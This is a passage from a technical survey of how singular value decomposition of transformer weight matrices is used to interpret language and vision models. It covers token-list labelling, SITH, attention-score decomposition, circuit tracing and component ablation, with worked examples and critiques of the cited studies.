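The symbol ⊙ denotes elementwise multiplication. Each row of W_up produces one number, which the gate multiplies by a value that depends on the token. The network therefore applies W_up with each row scaled by its gate value. Even a row with large entries has no effect on tokens for which its gate is zero.

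The scale of each row of W_up is arbitrary too. Kim notes that multiplying a row by any positive number and dividing the matching column of W_down by the same number doesn't change the model. However, this rescaling can change the SVD of both matrices. For example, doubling the first row of the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) moves its first read vector from (0.71, 0.71) to about (0.88, 0.47). The product of W_down, the gate values and W_up doesn't depend on the scaling, but it is a different matrix for each token.

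Manvi and Tajreen found that the raw W_up and W_V matrices of Gemma-2-2B failed their tests of whether components matter on real text. For W_up, they instead multiplied each row by its average gate value over a sample of text. This is closer to what the network does, but it gives less weight to rows whose gates rarely open, and it still depends on the arbitrary row scales. One of their fallback options also multiplies by W_down, which removes that dependence. For W_V, they fitted a linear map from the layer's input to the values after attention had mixed them. Both substitutes depend on the chosen text, so they lack one of the main advantages of working from weights.

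### Cutting a matrix into tiles

Manvi and Tajreen's main proposal is tiled SVD, which decomposes each block of neighbouring input columns separately. Their default tile width of 512 columns divides the 9,216-column MLP output matrix in Gemma-2-2B into 18 tiles. They keep the two largest components of each tile. The read vectors of different tiles are orthogonal, but their write vectors can overlap, as they can when a matrix is split into single columns.

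The table gives their measure, the average share of squared output per write vector above that of a random direction, for five layers.

| Layer | MLP output: tiles | MLP output: whole matrix | Attention output: tiles | Attention output: whole matrix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.126 | 0.012 | 0.192 | 0.080 |
| 6 | 0.107 | 0.016 | 0.346 | 0.097 |
| 12 | 0.122 | 0.015 | 0.202 | 0.090 |
| 18 | 0.172 | 0.016 | 0.383 | 0.102 |
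| 25 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.146 | 0.055 |

Tiles score higher in nearly every comparison, but their write vectors overlap, so the scores again count some of the output more than once. This is clearest for the attention output matrix, where the default settings give eight write vectors. In layer 18, the eight from the whole matrix together carry about 82% of the output. The shares of the eight from tiles add up to about three times the output, so many of them must point in similar directions. A fairer comparison would measure how much of the output each set can reconstruct. Manvi and Tajreen report such a measure for tiles, but compare it only with random directions.

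Tile boundaries are also a problem, because an MLP's neurons can be reordered without changing the network. Reordering them doesn't change the write vectors of the whole output matrix, but it changes which neurons share a tile, and therefore each tile's components. In the attention output matrix, a tile covers two complete heads, which is a more natural grouping. But the tile contains only W_O, so its components still depend on the choice of A.

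Manvi and Tajreen report that tiled SVD passed their tests on all 182 matrices they tried, seven in each of 26 layers. The thresholds are loose. Tiles have to beat random directions by only 0.005, or 0.002 for the substitutes for W_up and W_V. Another test checks whether adding a write vector to the stream changes the logits as the unembedding predicts, but it requires a rank correlation of only 0.05 and exempts the first six layers. The software also tries several tile widths and substitute matrices and keeps the best trial that passes. A perfect score under these rules is weak evidence that tiles are the right units. The MLP output matrix of layer 25 passes even though tiles do no better there than the whole matrix.

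## Naming a component from words, images or text

A reader cannot interpret a write vector of 1,024 numbers until someone translates it. In language models, translating singular vectors into words began with Millidge and Black's 2022 post. Later work has used phrases, images and passages of text instead. The choice affects which components get a name and how far a reader can trust that name.

### From a vector to a list of words

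The basic idea came from *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, in which Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) interpreted the weights of GPT-2-medium without running the model. They multiplied a neuron's input or output vector by the matrix of vocabulary vectors to get one score per token, then read the highest-scoring tokens. They did the same for single rows and columns of an attention head's matrices. Millidge and Black tried the code and judged the published examples cherry-picked, because most neurons gave lists with no common theme. Another problem is that the rows and columns inside a head depend on an arbitrary choice of inner coordinates. Millidge and Black kept the multiplication but replaced the neurons with singular vectors.

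Their procedure starts with the SVD of an OV matrix, W_in or W_out. They take one residual-stream vector from each component, which is the write vector for an OV matrix or W_out and the read vector for W_in. They multiply it by the unembedding W_U to get a score for each of the 50,257 tokens, then read the highest-scoring tokens.

Suppose the stream has only two numbers and the vocabulary vectors are (1, 3) for "fire", (1, 2) for "flame", (3, −1) for "the" and (−1, −2) for "snow". The write vector (0.32, 0.95) from the earlier example gives them scores of about 3.2, 2.2, 0 and −2.2, so a reader would probably name the component "fire". Reversing the vector's sign puts "snow" at the top. SVD does not determine the vector's sign, so both lists describe the component.

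A write vector's scores are, apart from the final normalisation, the changes in the logits that the component would cause if no later layer responded to what it wrote. Read vectors are harder to translate because their effect depends on which streams they match. The dot product of a read vector with the stream equals a weighted sum of the logits that the stream would produce, but finding the weights requires the pseudo-inverse of W_U, a matrix that undoes the unembedding. Dar and colleagues use the plain unembedding instead, because they found that the few largest entries of the pseudo-inverse version represent the whole vector poorly, and the full list of 50,000 tokens is too long to read.

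Even a plain list of a component's top tokens loses much of the information in its vector. Millidge and Black tried to rebuild the vector from those tokens and compared the result with the original. The cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one) was only about 0.5, so the rebuilt direction accounts for about a quarter of the original's squared length. They did not know why the loss was so large.

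The head they show first, head 10 in layer 22, gives an idea of what the lists look like at their best.

| Component | Words at the top of the list |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Very common words |
| 2 | Writing and written things |
| 3 and 4 | Recordings and ways of recording |
| 5 and 6 | Journals, newspapers and reading |
| 7 | Social media, especially Twitter |

Many heads have a broad subject like this one, with different components covering different parts of it. A head in layer 19 covers law, with separate components for lawsuits, prisons, insurance and marriages. Other heads are less consistent. Head 8 in layer 22 deals with places but has one component for computer operating systems, head 3 mixes cold weather, the undead and dogs, and several components of head 2 have no theme that Millidge and Black could find. The MLP matrices have no overall subject, but more of their components are readable.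 The OV matrices' lists have mostly stopped making sense by the 50th component, while the MLP matrices' lists still make sense beyond it and lose their themes by about the 100th.

### How many components are readable?

Millidge and Black spent about six hours labelling 960 components of GPT-2-medium by hand, the first 40 of W_in in each of the 24 layers. They counted a component as interpretable if at least roughly 70–80% of the tokens in its list fit one theme. They rejected lists with two themes and most doubtful cases. The share of interpretable components rose almost steadily with depth. Within a layer, the first component was usually unreadable, the middle ones were the clearest, and the last ones were less clear.

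Hand labelling was too slow for larger models, so GPT-3 was used instead. The first prompt presented a component's top tokens as a verbal aptitude test question about what most of the words had in common. A second prompt had GPT-3 check whether the proposed answer was right, and a component counted as interpretable only if it passed both. This procedure was applied to the first 30 components of the MLP matrices in each layer of GPT-2 small, medium and large. The share of interpretable components rose from about 40–50% in the early layers to about 80–90% in the late ones.

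The two methods give similar results across depth but different results across rank. GPT-3 accepted 70–80% of components at every rank from the 1st to the 30th, with no dip at the first component and no decline at later ones. Millidge and Black call this a major inconsistency and do not explain it.

Their prompt includes a worked example that lists common words and punctuation marks ("the", "and", "a", a comma, a full stop). The sample answer says that most of these words are prepositions, but only five of the fifteen entries are. A labeller that has seen this example will probably accept a list of frequent tokens. The first component tends to produce such lists, and the authors rejected them by hand.

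For the lower-ranked components, I would trust the hand labels somewhat more.

GPT-3 often produced themes for lists that had none, and the second prompt only partly fixed this. But there were no correct labels to check against, and Millidge and Black sometimes preferred GPT-3's label to their own. Mixing in lists from random directions, without telling the labeller, would give a false-positive rate for both manual and GPT-3 labelling.

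They ran one control, applying the whole procedure to matrices of random numbers, and found no themes. This shows that the unembedding doesn't make every direction look meaningful. The themes could still come from the statistics of text, regardless of what the network does with them.

### Readable topics without a network

In the token lists, the first component of nearly every matrix has the most frequent tokens at one end and the least frequent at the other. Later components sometimes have opposites at their two ends, such as fire and ice in head 3 of layer 22. Millidge and Black suggest that opposites can share a direction with little interference because they seldom occur together, like the two features that share a dimension in Shi and colleagues' example.

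Both oddities also turn up in a plain table of word counts. Take a court report and a football report with these counts:

| Word | Court report | Football report | First component | Second component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | 9 | 9 | 0.95 | 0 |
| judge | 3 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| court | 3 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| goal | 0 | 3 | 0.16 | −0.5 |
| match | 0 | 3 | 0.16 | −0.5 |

The last two columns are the write vectors of the table's SVD, with singular values of about 13.4 and 4.2. The first component is almost entirely the word "the". The second has law at one end and football at the other. Researchers in information retrieval have used SVD this way since around 1990 to find topics in collections of documents, and they call the method latent semantic analysis.

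A table of counts records which words occur together but performs no computation, and a network trained on text will learn some of the same statistics. Readable clusters in a weight matrix therefore don't show that the network uses each component as a unit, even when they look as neat as those in layer 22.

The SVD of the unembedding itself is a more realistic test, because it involves no attention head or MLP. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, decomposed this matrix in three open models. The matrix's write vectors already have one entry per token, so they can be read directly. In GPT-OSS-120B, the first component favours punctuation and common words, and later ones favour category nouns ("Colours", "Ages", "Batteries"), the vocabulary of formal specifications, and software terms. These clusters closely resemble those Millidge and Black found inside the network.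 A head whose write vectors happen to lie along strong directions of the unembedding would therefore produce readable lists whatever its function.

In Gemma-2-2B, the first component is the strongest and most coherent, with a singular value of 410, nearly four times the second. Its top tokens are words spelled with the long s of old books, such as "itſelf", which modern text hardly ever contains. Miyashita infers that digitised historical documents had a dominant influence on the matrix. The opposite explanation, that these tokens were very rare in training, seems at least as likely. Training lowers the score of a very rare token at nearly every step, and in nearly the same way for all rare tokens, so their rows may drift together.

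Miyashita also found words too offensive to print among the components of Qwen2.5-1.5B, both before and after instruction tuning, and recommends the method as a safety check before release. The check can show that these tokens have similar rows in the unembedding matrix, but not whether the model is likely to output them, because that depends on the residual streams that reach the matrix.

The objection therefore shows that a component's readability is not evidence that the model uses it, though the model may still do so. Testing whether it does requires an intervention or a measurement on real inputs. For instance, Millidge and Black found that deleting the "fire" component made "fire" less likely on a prompt that called for it. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* measures how much each MLP component of GPT-2 contributes to the model's predictions.

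A better control than random numbers would be to rotate a head's 64 write vectors at random within the space they span and label the results blind. This would help show whether SVD picks out the right directions. If the rotated vectors are as easy to interpret as the originals, the subject belongs to the head as a whole rather than to its individual components. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* avoids the issue by naming the whole space. It projects every token's unembedding vector onto the head's subspace and uses the result to pick representative tokens, so the choice of tokens does not depend on how SVD divides that space.

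### Early layers and attention scores

Moving from the last layer of GPT-2-medium toward the first, most lists have lost their themes by about layer 5. The lists that are still readable often concern form: adverbs ending in "-ly", numbers, punctuation or word fragments. Some of this probably reflects what early layers do, but the unembedding is also a poor way to interpret these layers, because many later layers transform what they write before it reaches the output.

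Manvi and Tajreen measured the mismatch with a logit test on Gemma-2-2B. The table gives the range of average rank correlations between the actual logit changes and those predicted from the unembedding. A correlation of 1 means that both put the tokens in the same order, and 0 means no relation.

| Layers | MLP output | Attention output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
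| 6–8 | 0.07 to 0.52 | 0.29 to 0.51 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| 13–17 | 0.14 to 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.51 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

In the first six MLP layers, the word list is almost uncorrelated with the component's effect on the output, so even a perfectly readable list would be a misleading description of that effect. The correlation rises with depth, as Manvi and Tajreen describe, but unevenly. The MLP correlations drop again in layers 13–17, and the attention ones stay near 0.5 or below from layer 13 until the last layer. The experiment used tiled components, one steering strength and at most eight short texts, so the exact values may not carry over to ordinary SVD. Those choices probably don't explain the near-zero values in the early MLP layers, because the same set-up reaches 0.91 at the end.

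Millidge and Black found that QK matrices gave much less readable lists than OV matrices. They suggest this is because attention scores often depend on grammar or position. An induction head, for example, works the same way whatever the current token is, so no list of words describes it. A simpler reason to expect less readable lists is that the unembedding is designed to translate outputs, and a QK component writes nothing to the residual stream. Both of its vectors have to be understood by what they match.

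### Phrases and images for a vision model

Researchers had named singular vectors in image models slightly earlier. *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (2022) decomposed the layers of convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, and measured how strongly each image activated each singular vector. It then used the images with the highest values to suggest a name for the vector. The top component was again the least informative. In VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs, it tended to respond to fur or hair, a texture that many classes share.

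CLIP allows a more direct translation because its image and text encoders map into the same space. Every phrase has a vector in that space, as does every direction in the image encoder's final stream. *From Weights to Concepts* uses this property in a method called SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads). SITH decomposes the OV matrices in the last four layers of a 24-layer CLIP model into 4,096 components and maps each component's write vector into the shared space. Its dictionary is ConceptNet, a collection of about 1.35 million words and phrases.

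Simply listing the nearest phrases would repeat the weakness of the token lists. A vector for "a red apple" might come out as "red" or as "apple", and the ten nearest phrases might all be shades of red. SITH instead tries to rebuild the vector as a sum of a few phrases with positive coefficients. It picks the phrase that matches the vector best, fits a coefficient, subtracts the result, and looks for a phrase that matches the remainder r. From the second phrase on, each candidate c gets the score

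r · c + λ × (average similarity of c to the phrases already chosen).

With λ at zero, the method cares only about rebuilding the vector, and the phrases tend to be a jumble. A higher λ keeps them on one subject at some cost in accuracy. These are three of the results with five phrases and λ at 0.3:

| Component | Phrases and coefficients |
| --- | --- |
| Layer 23, head 8, first | pink red (0.31), red telephone (0.16), red and white factors (0.15), scarlet reds (0.15), red background (0.14) |
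| Layer 22, head 7, first | late december (0.19), winterwear (0.18), barren trees in winter (0.17), winter buds (0.16), winter in valley (0.14) |
| Layer 20, head 4, first | two girls (0.21), doublepack (0.21), two combatants (0.19), comedy duos (0.17), two credit cards (0.16) |

The last row shows the advantage of a mixture. Its five phrases together clearly suggest "two of something", although none of them means that alone.

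*From Weights to Concepts* scores the explanations on how closely the sum matches the vector and on how coherent GPT-5-mini rates the phrases. SITH balances the two better than either the nearest phrases or the version without λ. No method rebuilds every vector well, even with 50 phrases. Still, replacing all the write vectors of the last layer with their rebuilt versions reduced accuracy negligibly on four image classification benchmarks. In another test, the images that best matched a vector generally fitted its phrases, most closely in the last layer.

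The dictionary has over a million phrases, so a greedy search can partly fit almost any direction, and a component's match should be compared with the match for random vectors. The method also depends on data slightly more than the paper claims. CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, and SITH corrects for this by subtracting averages, one of which comes from a collection of 12 million captioned images.

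Since the coefficients are positive, each explanation covers only one end of a vector, which makes some of the stranger findings harder to interpret. In the colour head of layer 23, the largest components pair a read vector for one colour with a write vector for another, such as orange with purple and yellow with blue. A yellow patch may make the head write blue, or the component may mainly distinguish the two colours. Labels for the opposite ends would help decide between these interpretations.

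The strongest evidence for the names comes from edits based on them. Waterbirds is a test set of birds on backgrounds that often do not match their habitat, and CLIP tends to classify the birds by background. GPT-5-mini rated from 1 to 5 how much each component's phrases concerned backgrounds or locations. The edit set the singular value of every component rated 3 or more to zero. The worst group is the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy.

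| Model | Overall accuracy | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original CLIP | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random components removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed, chosen from activations | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background components removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The random removals did slight harm, so choosing components by name found ones that matter for this bias. However, removing whole heads achieved most of the gain, and removing individual components instead added 0.9 points overall and 2.6 in the worst group.

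Other edits did much less. Scaling components up or down by their relevance to a task raised accuracy from 76.5% to 77.5% on flowers, from 36.6% to 36.9% on aircraft and from 50.1% to 50.9% on textures. Suppressing components named with violent or sexual phrases was intended to make the model retrieve safe content for unsafe queries. It raised the success rate from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for image queries, while a model trained for the purpose reached 46.3% and 62.3%. Names that are good enough for finding background features may be too rough for these tasks, or the relevant features may be spread over many components.

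Like the word lists, SITH's explanations get worse in earlier layers, declining from layer 23 back to layer 20. They also fit read vectors slightly less well than write vectors. The paper gives two likely reasons: the map into the shared space suits only the final stream, and ConceptNet has few phrases for the simpler visual patterns that earlier layers handle.

### Labels from passages of text

Running the model on text avoids translating a component into output words. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) treated singular vectors like the features of a sparse autoencoder and labelled them with an existing tool for such features. They took the top three components of each QK and OV matrix in all 512 heads of Llama 3.2-1B. Each component has two vectors, and each vector can take two signs, so there were 12,288 directions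 to label.

For each direction, they scanned five million tokens of the Pile, a large text collection, and measured how far the stream pointed in that direction. A language model wrote an explanation from the 16 passages with the highest values. To score the explanation, a model used it to predict which of 28 other examples activated the direction (8 of the 28 did). The F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, combines the share of the model's positive predictions that were right with the share of activating examples it found.

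Head 25 in layer 11 gave some of the clearest labels. In a QK component, the query side matches the token that attends and the key side matches the token it attends to.

| Vector | Label, shortened | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QK component 2, query side | Cultural and religious festivals | 0.96 |
| QK component 2, key side | Months, holidays and seasonal events | 1.00 |
| OV component 2, read vector reversed | Pumpkin spice and Halloween | 0.96 |
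| QK component 1, query side | "From" followed by a place | 0.85 |
| QK component 1, key side | "Inc", file extensions, abbreviations such as NY | 0.67 |

The second QK component lets a word like "pumpkin" attend to an earlier "Halloween". When Cho and colleagues set its singular value to zero, that attention weakened in their example. The first QK component of the same head deals with places, so a single name for the head would describe only part of what it does. These results suggest that QK vectors can be readable, at least in some heads, and that Millidge and Black's difficulty reading them came partly from the unembedding. However, Llama uses rotary position encoding, and Cho and colleagues decompose the matrix for distance zero.

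Cho and colleagues warn against inferring meaning from high scores, because earlier studies found that the same kind of labelling produces plausible explanations for random directions. Their baseline for random prediction, an F1 score of 0.143, is too low. With 8 positives among 28 examples, tossing a coin would score about 0.36 and always answering yes would score 0.44. The score of 0.67 for the key side of the places component is therefore closer to chance than their baseline implies, but the scores above 0.9 are still far above chance.

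Many directions scored zero. Cho and colleagues suggest that these have abstract or functional roles that a labeller looking for literal themes cannot express. A direction may also combine several features, so no single sentence would fit it. Low scores, the unembedding and a dictionary of phrases all fail to distinguish between these explanations.

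## Breaking attention scores into components

A label such as "months and holidays" describes the tokens that match one side of a QK component. It does not show whether that match made a head attend to a particular token on a particular prompt. To find out, one can split the attention score into one number per component.

Let r be the residual-stream vector of the token that attends, s the vector of a token it may attend to, and Ω the head's QK matrix, W_QᵀW_K. Replacing Ω with the sum of its components gives

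rᵀΩs = Σₖ (rᵀuₖ) σₖ (vₖᵀs).

A GPT-2 head has 64 such components. Component k contributes to the score only if one token's vector, r, has a part along uₖ and the other's, s, has a part along the matching direction vₖ. If r lies along u₁ and s lies along v₂, neither the first component nor the second contributes.

Cho and colleagues studied ten models with up to 32 billion parameters and extended this account to the whole head. They propose that information passes between two tokens if the tokens match both vectors of some QK component and the attended token also matches a read vector of the OV matrix.

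### Relative attention

Softmax cancels anything added equally to every token's score, so a component with large terms still has no effect on attention if it raises all the scores by the same amount.

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, deal with this by decomposing relative attention, which is a token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. For token j among m tokens with scores ℓ₁ to ℓₘ, it is

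ℓⱼ − (sum of the other scores) / (m − 1).

Anything that all the scores share cancels out. The quantity is also linear, so it still splits exactly into components, with s now being the vector of token j minus the average vector of the other tokens.

A token that gets more than an equal share of the attention, 1/m, has positive relative attention. Its exponentiated score exceeds the average of the other tokens' exponentiated scores. That average is at least the exponential of their average score, because the exponential function is convex. The token's score therefore exceeds the others' average score.

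Suppose a head has three components and the last token of an IOI prompt can attend to "Mary", "and" or "John". Each word's column lists the terms that the three components contribute to its attention score.

| Component | σ | rᵀu | "Mary" | "and" | "John" | Relative attention on "Mary" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 5 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
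| Third | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 | −3 | 7.5 |
| Total | | | 17 | 12 | 8 | 7 |

The first component contributes more than half of the score for "Mary", but it adds the same amount to the scores of the other two words. After division by √3 (the head has three inner dimensions), softmax gives "Mary" 94% of the attention. Removing the first component leaves this at 94%. Removing the third, which has the smallest singular value, cuts it to 26% and gives the most attention to "and".

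Relative attention only approximates softmax, because it weights all the competing tokens equally, while softmax depends mostly on the highest-scoring one. With scores of 3, 4 and −10, the first token has a relative attention of 6 but gets only 27% of the attention, less than the third it would get from an equal split.

### How many components matter at once

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, proposed that a few components usually account for a head's attention to a token. They ran GPT-2 small on 256 indirect object identification (IOI) prompts and looked at heads that were "firing", meaning that more than half of the attention went to one token. For each score, they set aside the largest group of terms whose sum was zero or less and counted the rest. Usually 20 or fewer of the 64 terms remained, and often two or three. The number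 was also small on the openings of 256 unrelated passages of text.

These early counts used raw scores, so they could include components that raised every token's score and had no effect. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) repeated the analysis with relative attention. They used Pythia-160M, a small open model with published snapshots from throughout training, and followed 12 heads that earlier work had linked to the IOI task. In the trained model, one to four components were typically enough to reach a head's relative attention, and this number fell during training. The counts were also small for most of the heads they examined in GPT-2 on 128 prompts.

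The count is the smallest number of terms whose sum is at least the total. It is weaker evidence than it looks because negative terms lower the total, making it easier to reach. For example, the terms 5, 5, 5, −4, −4 and −4 add up to 3, so one term is enough to reach the total although all six are large. Even 64 independent random numbers with a mean of zero would often give a low count. If their sum were one standard deviation above zero, the four or five largest would usually be enough to reach it.

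A second measure in the same study avoids this problem. It is the square of the terms' average absolute value, divided by the average of their squares. It equals 1 if all the terms have the same size and 1/n if only one of n terms is nonzero. In the three-component example, the terms 0, −0.5 and 7.5 give 0.38, close to the minimum of 0.33. Averaged over the 12 Pythia heads, this measure also fell during training, so the terms did become more unequal.

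Franco, Loughridge and Crovella call this pattern sparse attention decomposition. They tested whether it arises because a few singular values dominate each matrix by rotating the singular vectors at random while keeping the singular values. The fall during training disappeared, so the pattern depends on where the singular vectors point relative to the vectors in the residual stream. Franco and colleagues attribute it to singular vectors lining up with features, as happens in a toy model they trained.

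Rotating the singular vectors in the control changes the matrix, so its terms no longer add up to the head's real scores. A stricter test would keep Ω fixed and split it into rank-one terms another way, for example along random orthogonal read directions within the space the head reads. If those terms were just as unequal, sparsity would be little evidence about SVD in particular. The Pythia curves also come from a single prompt, although the results for GPT-2, which uses a different kind of position encoding, make a fluke less likely.

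The largest terms in Pythia often came from the components with the smallest singular values. A term can be large despite a small σₖ if both tokens strongly match the component's vectors, as in the example. Keeping only a head's top few components, as one would for compression, could therefore discard the ones that determine where it attends. But components with small singular values tend to have the least stable vectors.

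### Heads that use many components

Sparsity varies with what a head does. Franco and Crovella (2024) compared four heads from the IOI circuit when those heads were firing. In papers on GPT-2 small, 8.6 means head 6 of layer 8, with both counted from zero.

| Head | Role | Components used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.11 | Attends to the previous token | Mostly one |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | About six |
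| 9.9 | Name mover | A larger set, with 12 that recur in at least 100 firings |
| 3.0 | Finds an earlier copy of the same token | A broad set |

Head 3.0 is the clearest example of a head that does not decompose sparsely. It has to compare two tokens along many directions to tell whether they are identical, and each direction adds a little to the score. A head that weighted all these directions equally would have equal singular values, so SVD's choice of components would be arbitrary. In Pythia, too, some of the 12 heads became much less sparse than others. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella suggest that these heads may respond to more features at once.

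Name mover 9.9 falls between these extremes. Its 12 recurring read vectors span a space in which names have clearly larger projections than other words. As a group, the components have an interpretable function, but this test does not identify a separate meaning for each one.

When the four heads were not firing, their scores also depended on a small, consistent set of components, but a different one. Some components contributed strongly negative terms that seemed to keep a head from firing. The 2024 method traced only positive contributions, so it could show why a head attended to a token but not what had stopped it from attending elsewhere.

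### Talking Heads

Each residual-stream vector r is the sum of the outputs of earlier parts of the model, so each match rᵀuₖ is a sum with one term per source. Comparing these terms can show which earlier head supplied the direction that a later head responds to.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, began with the weights. They used the composition score of Elhage and colleagues, which multiplies an earlier head's matrix by a later head's and divides the size of the product by the sizes of the two factors. Applied to whole heads in GPT-2 small, it was too noisy to pick out pairs already known to work together. They then applied it to one OV component at a time. For the query side of a later head, the score of a component σuvᵀ simplifies to

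‖Ωᵀu‖ / ‖Ω‖,

where the lower norm is the Frobenius norm. The component's own singular value cancels, leaving only how strongly the later head reads the direction u.

Single components now stood out. The third component of S-inhibition head 8.6 had a score with name mover 9.9 that was five standard deviations above the head's average. The other S-inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9 and 8.10, each had a dominant component too. On the value side, head 3.0 compares tokens along many directions but passes its signal to the S-inhibition heads mainly through two components. Merullo and colleagues found no such outliers where a previous-token head supplies the keys of an induction head, so the pattern does not hold for every known connection.

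*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* attributes the noise in whole-head scores to the extra weight they give directions with large singular values. Its alternative ignores singular values and measures only how much the spaces that two heads write and read overlap. This recovered known IOI connections more clearly, without choosing any single component. The two measures had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 across all pairs of heads, but were hardly correlated among the top 3% of pairs, where researchers would look for connections.

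Merullo and colleagues tested whether their components mattered by setting one singular value at a time to zero and measuring how much more head 9.9 attended to the right name than to the wrong one. Removing the component with the highest composition score generally reduced this difference by 7–14%, but had little effect in head 7.3. The average difference fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept only that component in each S-inhibition head, and to 0.04 when they instead kept only the component with the largest singular value.

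Replacing a head's whole output with a multiple of one component's write vector made head 9.9 avoid either the first name or the second. The sign and size of the multiple determined which name it avoided, regardless of which was correct. The write vector therefore seems to encode a position in the text rather than a particular name.

In another test, they swapped the signals along these components between nearly identical prompts. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference between the two names, but the model switched to the other name on only 35% of prompts. For a vector optimised for this task, the corresponding figures were 111.5% and 45.1%. The S-inhibition components evidently carry most of the relevant signal, but something else often still determines which name the model chooses.

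The last experiment used longer lists. The prompt named several objects, then repeated all but one in a different order, and GPT-2 had to supply the missing one. Setting three S-inhibition components to chosen values raised accuracy with three objects from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, the modified model reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. But Merullo and colleagues chose the values according to the position of the correct answer, so the gain shows how much control these components have over the output and does not offer a way to improve the model when the answer is unknown.

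### Tracing a whole circuit

*Talking Heads* used an existing account of the IOI circuit to choose which heads to compare. Franco and Crovella automated the search in 2024 and let the relevant components vary with the prompt. Their procedure starts at a head that is firing and selects the components responsible for its score. It then projects each earlier head's output onto the selected components' vectors and keeps the smallest set of heads that supplies at least 70% of the total. The process repeats from any of those heads that are also firing.

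In a trace from three name movers, the most frequent connections linked 21 heads. These included 11 of the 16 heads from the original IOI study that the trace could reach, giving a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.69. A similar trace that did not select components missed most of the known heads, because nearly every earlier head writes something into the 64 dimensions that a later head reads. The precision is hard to interpret because some of the ten other heads may take part in the task but be missing from the original study.

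Franco and Crovella then removed individual signals or doubled them. Nearly every removal they tested lowered the logit of the right name relative to the wrong one, and doubling raised it. Exceptions included some removals that reduced a name mover's attention to its target but improved the model's answer. The edits were small, with the cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after generally above 0.999. As a control, they made the same edits along an equal number of the head's unselected components.

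In their 2025 paper, they made the question more precise by looking for the smallest set of earlier parts and the smallest subspace without which the head would not have attended to the token. Their method uses relative attention and needs only one run of the model per prompt. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) refined it by treating every pairing of an earlier part with a single component as a separate candidate signal, and by replacing relative attention with the actual softmax. They ranked the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight and removed them in order until the weight fell below a threshold. Most of the resulting signals use a single singular direction.

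The table compares the average size of the IOI circuits from the two methods. The last column gives the share of the newer method's signals whose automatic labels passed a statistical test.

| Model | Parts, 2025 | Parts, 2026 | Connections, 2025 | Connections, 2026 | Labels that passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 | 50% |
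| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

The smaller circuits still account for the attention weights by the method's own standard, so many of the earlier connections were probably artefacts of using a linear function in place of softmax. The labels call for more caution, because directions chosen at random might also pass the test used to check them. A label passes if a language model accepts it more often for texts that activate the signal strongly than for random texts.

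The traces still reveal differences that a list of heads would miss. GPT-2 small uses name mover 9.9 whichever name comes first, but the signals that determine where it attends differ sharply between the two orders. When the correct name comes second, four heads mark it with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 responds to that signal. When the correct name comes first, the labels are vaguer and refer to repeated or parallel structure. This is consistent with the positional signal that Merullo and colleagues found using a different method.

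In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for the same task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese group first by the order of the names and then by language. Circuits for different languages share many heads but use partly different signals within them. More closely related languages have more similar circuits, with correlations of 0.83 for grammatical distance and 0.88 for family distance, although these are based on only six language pairs.

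The 2026 traces can show that an MLP wrote a direction that an attention head then used, but not what caused the MLP to write it.

### Control signals shared by many heads

Attention heads often have nothing useful to copy, but softmax forces their attention weights to add to one. Many heads then put most of their attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Franco and Crovella's poster on the 2025 paper, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, traces attention sinks to what they call control signals. These signals lie in the token that receives the attention in GPT-2 and in the token that attends in Gemma-2 2B.

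The singular vectors involved are nearly identical across several heads. Franco and Crovella describe this as a surprising degree of global coordination, since a single direction in the residual stream can affect many heads at once. This also complicates experiments, because removing such a direction from the stream changes every head that reads it. To isolate how one head uses the direction, an experiment can remove it from that head's input only.

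The resemblance could also arise without coordination. Vectors in the residual stream are unevenly distributed, and Franco, Loughridge and Crovella note that some singular vectors may align with directions that are overrepresented among a model's features. Several heads could then have nearly the same singular vector because the same direction dominates all their inputs.

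## Removing, scaling and masking components

Franco and Crovella's traces show which components contributed to a head's attention on a given prompt. To test whether the model depends on a component, researchers change the component and run the model again. Multiplying the i-th singular value by a number m turns W into

W + (m − 1)σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ.

Multiplying the component σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ by m changes the matrix's output for an input x by (m − 1)σᵢ(vᵢᵀx)uᵢ. Setting m to 0 removes the component, 0.5 halves it, 2 doubles it and −1 reverses its sign.

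### Deleting "fire"

Deletion has a closed form, W − σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, and needs no data or optimisation. Because W maps vᵢ to σᵢuᵢ, erasing the read vector from every input, or the write vector from every output, gives the same matrix:

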